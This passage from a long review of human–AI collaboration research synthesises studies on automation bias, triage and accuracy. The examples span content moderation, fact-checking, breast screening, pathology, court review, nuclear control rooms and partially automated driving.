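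An aid's reliability also depends on which cases one counts. The FAA wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before aircraft come too close, was accurate enough to display more widely. Rein and colleagues found that the software's reliability was above their interval of 39 to 72% if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below the interval if they left those pairs out.

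The thresholds of 70% reliability for an aid and a 30% word error rate for a transcript measure different things. Reliability is the share of cases classified correctly, and its threshold concerns whether people perform better, while the word error rate counts wrong words, and its threshold concerns whether people finish sooner. If half of all cases contain a problem, an alarm that went off at random would be 50% reliable, but a recogniser that guessed words at random would get almost none right.

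### What it takes to beat the machine

Let *R* be the machine's reliability, *a* the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and *b* the share of its wrong advice that the person catches and corrects. The pair's accuracy is then

*Ra* + (1 − *R*)*b*.

The pair beats the machine only if the person corrects more of its errors than they introduce by rejecting right answers. This means that the share of right advice they reject, 1 − *a*, has to be less than

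*b*(1 − *R*) / *R*.

Suppose the person corrects half of the machine's errors, so *b* is 50%.

| Machine's reliability | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the person corrects | Right answers they can reject before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 150 of 700 (21%) |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

A person who rejects one right answer in ten therefore improves on the 70% machine's accuracy but lowers the 95% machine's. In 1,000 cases with the 95% machine, they correct 25 errors and introduce 95, which gives the opening example's 88% accuracy. They could have rejected up to 18% of the right answers and still beaten their unaided accuracy of 80%.

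How well people do with a machine's advice depends on which advice they follow, as well as how often they follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they overrule the AI only when it is wrong, but 33% if they overrule it only when it is right.

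The table also assumes that people go on correcting half of the errors as the machine improves, which may be optimistic. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to checking AI systems. With the kinds of AI assistance tested, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose. In the formula, *b* fell while *Ra* rose by more, so overall accuracy alone would not have shown the fall in *b*.

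### What the pooled experiments found

The best-known evidence on both comparisons is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the machines in it are now well out of date. It includes only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These 106 experiments, from 74 papers, supplied 370 effect sizes (differences in average performance, divided by the standard deviation).

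On average, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The pair beat both by an average of 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
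|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 items on both tasks. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. With the reviews, they introduced four more errors per 100 than they corrected. The difference therefore came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

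The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair fell 0.27 short of the better of the person alone and the machine alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, though this average comes from 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

Comparing the pair with "the better of the two" is a little unfair, because the researchers identified the winner after seeing the results, while an employer has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. The shortfall may also have reflected the experiments' age or design. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers and found that most of the research had overlooked ways to help people learn,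 such as telling them whether their answers had been right. Where people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the pair tended to beat both the person alone and the machine alone. Results were worse where people got explanations without feedback. These comparisons are between different studies, so they can't show that feedback caused the difference.

A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same pattern with generative AI. Its AI agents searched for papers and had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them by late October 2026. The pair did better than the person alone by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments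 may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers could be wrong.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes (9%) came with a test of the AI alone. The other 91% can show that a person did better with an aid than without it, but not whether the two together did better than the aid alone.

### When the machine is better than the experts

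This gap in the evidence matters more now that machines outperform experts at some tasks. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, tested OpenAI's o1 models, which are now two years old. On 79 cases from a Boston emergency department, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it 66% of the time at triage, when doctors knew least about the patient. Two experienced doctors did so 54% and 48% of the time. In persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat championship debaters and was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

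Brodeur and colleagues also cite results for an earlier model, GPT-4, on difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors had a median score of 74% without it and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Using GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, and left them well below what the model achieved alone.

The machine may work alone only in experiments, so it may not follow that the doctors should have left the cases to it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some had help from one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using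 the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, a lower rate than people without them.

Part of the loss happened before anyone could accept or reject advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of their conversations with people, and the misses often occurred because people had left out symptoms. People then omitted many of the correct suggestions from their answers. The formula's *R* was about 95% when the models were tested alone and much lower in use. A patient at home has no doctor to write up the case, so 95% was not a realistic figure for them.

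Combining people with a strong machine may gain little, even when both have good information. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have added 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The methods the researchers tried added 0.4. By contrast, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that statistically combining diagnoses from doctors and language models was more accurate than using either group alone. The doctors gave their own diagnoses and software combined them with the models' diagnoses, so nobody had to decide when to overrule a machine.

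### What a trial would have to measure

Trials could settle much of the dispute by testing the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting all three results, as does *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article about medical AI. Researchers would also need to report *a* and *b* separately, because one person may accept too many of the machine's errors while another, in an equally accurate pair, rejects too much of its good advice.

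In tests, the machine should get the information it would have in practice, which in medicine may mean a patient's own incomplete account. Researchers should also record how long people take, since a pair that only matches the machine's accuracy has used a person's time without improving on it.

Comparing accuracy alone can also give the wrong answer when some errors do much more harm than others. The person in the opening example corrects 25 of the machine's errors per 1,000 cases and introduces 95. If each corrected error would have done more than 3.8 times as much harm as each new one, the pair does less harm than the machine alone, despite being wrong more than twice as often.

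## Should an aid advise on every case or decide some cases alone?

People advised by a machine must decide when to overrule it, and they often decide badly. An organisation can spare them many of these decisions through *triage*, in which the machine decides some cases alone and sends the rest to people. The alternative is for the machine to advise on every case and for a person to make each decision.

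The choice matters most where there are many cases and little is at stake in each. Content moderators, who decide which posts break a platform's rules, could never review everything that users upload. According to its enforcement report, TikTok removed about 189 million videos from April to June 2025, about 164 million of them automatically. It later reinstated about 7 million, or 4% of those removed. That percentage is a poor estimate of the error rate because it leaves out wrongly removed videos that nobody reviewed again and harmful ones that stayed up.

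### When dividing the cases helps

Compared with letting the machine decide everything, triage raises accuracy by

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the machine's accuracy on them).

People can therefore help even if they are worse than the machine overall, as long as they are better on the cases they receive.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this by having an AI and human raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI, a fact-checker that searched the web, was right on 87.7% of them. Online raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several of them voted. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. When its confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced its verdict with the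 raters' vote.

This sent 280 sentences (15%) to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The formula gives a gain of 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points, and accuracy did rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

The 0.4-point gain in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also came from triage, and was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to show which questions people should answer. On questions about spotting deception, its confidence did not predict whether it was right. In one of the three sets of deception questions, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% against 81.7%), but triage could not find the cases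 where they could help.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for the best way to divide cases between people and the AI in the fact-checking experiment where people were overconfident in their own judgement. They measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence, which let them compare policies without explaining why people erred. Under the best policy, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and passed the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from the automation, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. This makes sense because a prediction that a statement has about a 50% chance of being true gives people very little information.

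### Rules for when to trust the machine

People can also decide in advance which of a machine's decisions to accept. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people write rules such as "if a comment contains this word and the classifier labels it toxic, report it". Comments that no rule covers go to a person or another system. One rule can settle thousands of comments that a person would otherwise have to decide one by one with the machine's advice.

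The researchers recruited 240 crowd workers and asked each for at least ten rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the researchers had used to train the classifier. The other half worked with Reddit comments, which it had not been trained on. For comparison, some workers in each half wrote plain keyword rules, which report every comment containing a given word, whatever the classifier predicts. Reddit's moderators already use a tool that works this way. The main measure was *precision*, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

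On both Wikipedia and Reddit, the workers' rules made the classifier more precise than it was alone, but they beat plain keyword rules only on Wikipedia. The classifier was good at detecting whether a Wikipedia comment used "you" as part of an attack, which a keyword rule can't do. It was much less reliable on Reddit, where Lai and colleagues found that even among comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, about two in five were harmless. Some slurs on Reddit were also such strong evidence of toxicity that a moderator could report every comment containing them and do about as well without the classifier.

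Some workers also saw a list of the words the classifier relied on most. They wrote rules faster, but their combined rules were less precise on Reddit, perhaps because the list included swear words that often appear in harmless comments there.

The workers weren't moderators and spent only about ten minutes on their rules, so experienced moderators might do better. But a platform that adopts a ready-made classifier is usually in the same situation as in the Reddit case, and may not know how much accuracy the classifier has lost. When the researchers tried a version of their classifier on a real Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

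### Advice to people who moderate

Google's video reviewers have limited time for each video and hundreds of detailed policies to remember. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, gave them software that marked the parts of a video most likely to break a rule, and let them accept or reject each suggestion. An earlier version only graphed the risk along the timeline. On ordinary traffic, adding the suggestions raised the reviewers' precision by 10% and the share of violating videos they caught by 6%, both in relative terms. Reviews took 3% longer, but reviewers marked 24% more violations per video.

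The researchers saw little sign of automation bias. Reviewers accepted 35% of the suggestions, close to the researchers' 40% minimum for the share that should be right. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer could also reach 35% by accepting suggestions at random. Stronger evidence is that 56% of the violations reviewers marked did not overlap with any suggestion, so reviewers were still looking at the rest of the video.

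An aid's hints don't always save time. *VideoModerator* (2021) tested a tool for screening shopping videos, and people using it took 32.5 seconds per video instead of 39.6 and were right 72% of the time instead of 62%. But in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviews of AI-generated adverts took a median of 4.1 minutes with an AI's findings and 2.9 without them. Hints can save time by showing reviewers where to look, but reviewers also have to judge each finding.

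One reviewer in the advert study went through the same adverts with and without the AI's findings. Without them, the reviewer's median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes over the first 20 adverts to 1.5 over the last 20, and the share of scenes marked as showing the product wrongly fell from 25% to 12%. With the findings, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. The findings seem to have helped keep the reviewer's attention from fading, but this is only one person, and some of the extra marks may have been wrong.

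Gram Vaani, a social enterprise in India, used both arrangements at once to moderate forums where people leave voice messages by ordinary phone. In *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation*, Khullar, Burnwal and colleagues (2021) describe a filter that rejected blank recordings on its own and a speech recogniser that gave moderators draft transcripts. They timed 13 moderators with and without these tools.

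The filter saved about 12 seconds on each message the moderators accepted. The drafts saved an average of 57 seconds per full transcript. They saved 208 seconds on recordings longer than 100 seconds but added 25 seconds on those lasting 20 to 40 seconds. Moderators said the drafts were useful when no more than 10 to 15% of the words were wrong, which is close to the break-even point in Iceland's parliament.

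The moderators also liked the shorter queue. One said the team used to get anxious when 500 messages arrived in a day. But in testing, the filter classified 33 of 2,882 good recordings as blank, or about one in 87, and it was somewhat less accurate in actual use. Moderators can correct a bad draft, but when the filter rejects a real message, no moderator hears it or knows it was rejected.

Advice can also change whose side people take. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform that asks its users to vote on such cases. Fifty ordinary users of such platforms judged the disputes, some with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had added details that might sway people unfairly, such as an offer of compensation or a link that led nowhere.

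People judging alone showed five biases towards the more powerful party. The suggestions weakened most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, using the best reasons given by Dianping's voters, so a real AI might give worse advice.

### When accepting is easier than correcting

People can often accept a suggestion with one click, but may have to do the task themselves if they disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors.

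The rule for when a check is worth making can be extended to cover this. If fixing an error that the check finds takes an extra time *k*, checking pays on average when

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *k*) > *c*.

Suppose an annotator loses 10 minutes if an error gets through, and a 2-minute check catches 80% of errors. If corrections take no time, checking saves the annotator time on average when more than 25% of suggestions are wrong. If each correction takes 5 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%. If it takes 10, checking never saves time, and an annotator who happens to notice an error has no selfish reason to report it.

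Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. Beck and colleagues had asked about these attitudes a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey, so participants could not have been explaining their behaviour after the fact, as Skitka's students might have been. Sceptics might do less well with an AI that is nearly always right, because they would have more good suggestions to reject. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, unlike the fiftyfold increase in the maze experiment.

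An aid can make more suggestions when they are easy to reject. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023), 78 professional annotators marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. One group worked without AI, one had an AI that suggested only likely faces, and one had a "zealous" AI that also suggested doubtful ones. The group with the zealous AI finished sooner and missed fewer faces.

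This is probably because one kind of error took much more work to fix than the other. An annotator could delete a false face from every frame with two clicks, but had to draw a missing one by hand and adjust it as the person moved. False alarms were therefore less of a nuisance than in the cry-wolf experiments, where people had to interrupt another task to investigate each one. After the researchers took the AI away from everyone, they found that working with the cautious AI had harmed annotators' performance, so the choice of aid may also affect what people learn.

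### Which kinds of help survive a wrong answer

An aid that advises on every case will sometimes be wrong, and the form of its advice affects how much harm its errors do. European law requires platforms to let users report illegal posts. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of reporting by asking 450 people in Germany to choose which legal provision a post had broken. Some had an AI that suggested one provision and gave a reason, while others had an AI that listed arguments for and against several. Each participant with an AI saw two illegal posts, one with correct AI output and one with output that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

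| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply that listing arguments makes people more accurate overall if the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. Below that, the single suggestion is faster and slightly more accurate. Wrong provisions that closely resembled the right one misled people most, and these are probably also the errors a good AI is most likely to make. The arguments didn't improve the explanations people wrote to support their reports.

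Jain and colleagues compared more kinds of help on the 280 sentences that triage had sent to people because the AI was unsure about them. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output. The results below are for individual raters.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
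| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two AI outputs arguing opposite sides | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained most when it was right and lost most when it was wrong, so on average they did not clearly improve. Evidence alone was the only form of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw only evidence had no verdict to defer to, and a quotation from a web page can be accurate and relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Search results without the selected quotations had no clear effect, which suggests that much of the benefit came from finding the right passage.

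In a follow-up, the majority vote of raters who saw evidence was 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences, and the whole system's accuracy rose to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unaided raters' votes. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the raters with evidence took part later and some had already practised the task. By a final round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer clearly helped raters with the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate.

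In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. The study therefore did not test evidence alone. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points when the AI was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, though the second gain could be chance. The answers did no measurable harm, but they gave little help in catching the AI's errors. People also tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was right.

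The same researchers tried splitting each question into smaller ones and sending people only the parts that the AI had low confidence in. This helped with questions about long texts but not with spotting deception. For deception, the software produced smaller questions about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

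### Triage in breast screening

The largest field test of triage is the MASAI trial in Sweden, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

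| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Total readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The last row helps show whether they missed more dangerous tumours, since a cancer that appears between screenings may be one the radiologists overlooked. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be chance, but the trial established that the rate was not meaningfully higher with AI.

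At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software did not decide any case alone. It also showed radiologists its risk scores and marked suspicious areas, so the MASAI trial tested triage and advice together and did not measure their separate effects. The trial's results were still much better than those of the experiment in which radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions. One possible reason is that the software in MASAI changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, which helps even if they misjudge its advice.

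### The cases that are left

Triage that removes the easy cases makes each hour of the remaining work harder. Suppose a moderator has 80 easy posts that take half a minute each and 20 hard ones that take 4 minutes each. All 100 take two hours. If a machine settles the easy posts, the queue shrinks by 80%, but the hard posts still take 80 minutes. The moderator faces 15 of them an hour instead of 10, with no easy ones in between. If the hard posts are also the disturbing ones, a full day of them could be exhausting. The Indian moderators found their shorter queue a relief, but their filter had removed blank recordings, which were tedious rather than restful.

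People who see only the cases that raise an alarm may also lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. With the screening aid that was right 95% of the time, 2% of all cases contained a problem, compared with 28% of those that raised an alarm. People may come to expect problems and see them where there are none, or they may get used to bad cases and let milder ones through. None of the moderation or fact-checking studies followed people long enough to test this, and MASAI couldn't test it because its radiologists also read the low-risk mammograms.

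An organisation could reduce the risk by mixing a random sample of cases the machine has already decided into people's work. This would also reveal errors that nobody would otherwise see, though rare ones would take a long time to find.

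## Do experts at work behave like laboratory volunteers?

Most findings about complacency come from students using simulators in which the automated aids failed several times an hour. Critics doubt that trained people behave the same way at work, where failures are rarer and mistakes can hurt someone. The critics' best-known evidence comes from nuclear operators.

### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

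Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the existing experiments were a sound basis for designing complex workplaces in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They then tested the lumberjack claim, that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They used data from an experiment originally run for another purpose, in which eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room.

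The aid was a computer system that led crews through a procedure for testing pressure-relief valves. Each crew worked once by hand and once with each of three degrees of automation. In every scenario one valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close a second valve to block it. The fault mattered again later, first when something else went wrong in the plant and then when the reactor shut down automatically.

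Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation. They found no clear effect on workload or on how crews handled the valve. If the lumberjack claim applied here, crews with more automation should have had less work, poorer awareness and more trouble with the valve.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the aid in this experiment never failed. The aid was there to help the crew deal with a failed valve, so it would be no surprise if a more capable aid did no harm. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, which half of the lumberjack claim is about.

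They disputed the measure of awareness too. After each scenario, operators had rated the importance of various plant readings, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' answers. But an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own reports fitted the lumberjack claim better, since operators said they felt more "out of the loop" as automation increased.

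Eight crews is also a small sample. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least 1.15 times its standard deviation across crews, which is a very large effect. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), where they added data from two more scenarios, still found no clear effect, and kept their conclusion.

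A fault in the equipment beneath the automation is realistic to test, because many accidents start that way. In 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines jet approaching Amsterdam led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' power, and the crew noticed too late. But that bad reading made the automation itself do the wrong thing, whereas the nuclear crews' aid merely couldn't go on to the next step. The experiment is decent evidence that automation need not make skilled crews worse at handling faults in a plant, but it provides little evidence about what they do when the aid misleads them.

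An older experiment came closer to testing that. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, as the lumberjack claim predicts, though that difference could have been due to chance.

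Experience may also help experts predict when an aid will fail. Volunteers in most laboratory studies can learn only how often it fails, because experimenters usually make the failures random. At work, failures often follow a pattern. A captioner who has used the same speech recogniser for a year knows that it often gets drug names wrong, and can listen more carefully for those.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

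Experiments have tested how doctors respond to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported on 27 radiologists who each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

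| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two, with 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as the fake AI. The others did worse because they followed most of its errors and rejected about a fifth of its correct ratings.

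The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the comparison within each reader a strong design, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The figures also compare mammograms given correct suggestions with mammograms given wrong ones. They don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion, so some of the gap could come from harder images.

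A smaller experiment did include that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI's mark was a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

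Those very experienced readers may have been just three people, so the result doesn't prove that experts are immune. But experience greatly reduced the influence of wrong advice in both experiments.

An aid can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI wrongly cleared some mammograms that showed cancer. On these cases, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests complacency more than automation bias.

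These radiologists seem to have trusted the AI too much, while the radiologists who read chest X-rays with CheXpert gave its predictions too little weight. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. CheXpert gave probabilities, which a radiologist has to combine with their own opinion, but a BI-RADS category is a single answer that a tired reader can accept as it is. Another possible reason is that the fake AI had just been right ten times in a row.

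### Pathologists against the clock

When a tumour sample goes for genetic testing, a pathologist first estimates what share of its cells are cancerous, because the test may miss a mutation if too few are. Pathologists usually do this by eye, and often disagree. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make the estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI's estimate on the screen. More than half had over 15 years' experience. The experts did half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

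The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. It still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% cancer cells, which one kind of DNA sequencing requires. A case counted if the expert's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold without AI but moved to the wrong side with a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 cases, or 7%. In another 29 cases, the expert's estimate moved from the wrong side to the correct side with a correct AI estimate.

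The experts' estimates became more accurate on average, but when they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, the switch was harmful more often than helpful. An employer who looked only at the average error would miss this, even though the threshold determines whether the sample is fit for the test.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have caused such an error, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. But pathologists who repeat an estimate after two weeks sometimes give a different answer anyway. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so it isn't clear how many of the 38 changes the AI caused.

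Time pressure didn't make these errors more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But they were larger, at an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4. With so few cases this could be chance, though another result points the same way. Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much weight the experts gave to their own earlier estimate and to the AI's:

| | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
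|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Suppose an expert working alone would estimate 20% and the AI's estimate is 40%. With these weights, the expert's final answer would be about 28% without the countdown and 30% with it. If the true figure is 20%, both answers are on the wrong side of the threshold, and the one given under the countdown is slightly further off.

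Rosbach and colleagues call this shift towards the AI's number *anchoring*, which means giving too much weight to a figure one has been shown. But averaging two estimates is usually sensible if they are about equally good, and the researchers themselves cite work that treats a weight of about 50% as rational. The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though not as far, which is better evidence of a bias.

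More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance, measured from 0 (ignoring the AI's answer) to 1 (adopting it), was 0.06 lower at each successive level of experience. There were four levels, so pathologists with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. Relying less on the AI protects experts from bad advice, but it may also mean they benefit less from good advice.

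### Law students in place of court staff

Wrong advice did much less harm in a study of court work. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the company. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles check up to 30,000 requests for these judgments each year and have about four minutes for each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that the court should have denied 4% of the requests outright and awarded less money in another 10%.

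The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. For each legal requirement, it indicated whether the case met the requirement and quoted the relevant passage from the files. They tested it in a study of 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. About half of the students had the assistant.

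On average across seven requirements, students were right 88% of the time without the assistant and 94% with it, while the assistant alone was right 93% of the time. Students with the assistant also took 26% less time. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones.

The quotations probably helped. Finding the date of a debtor's last payment in 55 pages of documents is slow, but checking a quoted date takes a moment, so the quotations lowered *c* in the rule for when a check is worth making. A suggested BI-RADS category does not lower *c*, because the radiologist still has to read the whole mammogram to check it. The assistant was also right far more often than the fake AI in the mammogram experiment.

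The students were not court staff, however, and this could matter. Much of their improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases. Of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, students caught 8 without the assistant and 9 with it. They improved more on cases where the company had asked for too much money, catching 11 of 18 without the assistant and 17 with it.

Court staff seem to have the opposite weakness. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Staff who approve nearly everything can't gain much from an assistant that discourages needless rejections. They might gain more than the students did from one that points out defects, but only if they acted on its warnings in the four minutes they have for each case.

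### Drivers with their own lives at stake

The people in these experiments could not hurt anyone by being wrong, but drivers can hurt themselves and others. Many new cars have partial automation, which steers within the lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road. If high stakes were enough to keep people checking the automation, drivers should be good at it.

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a month-long study of people driving a Volvo with its Pilot Assist system. The drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something else with their eyes and hands when the system was on. Some learned to do this while still meeting the system's attention requirements, for example by nudging the wheel every so often.

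These drivers took up other tasks on their own, whereas laboratory studies of complacency usually had to assign people a second task. The drivers also had weeks to get used to the system, which gave Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop time to take effect.

Crash records are harder to interpret. In July 2024, IIHS reported that partial automation gave no safety benefit beyond that of crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. Driver inattention may cancel out any benefit from the automated steering and speed control, or those functions may never have prevented many crashes. IIHS didn't show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous. Most of the cars studied were from the 2010s, and newer systems may do better.

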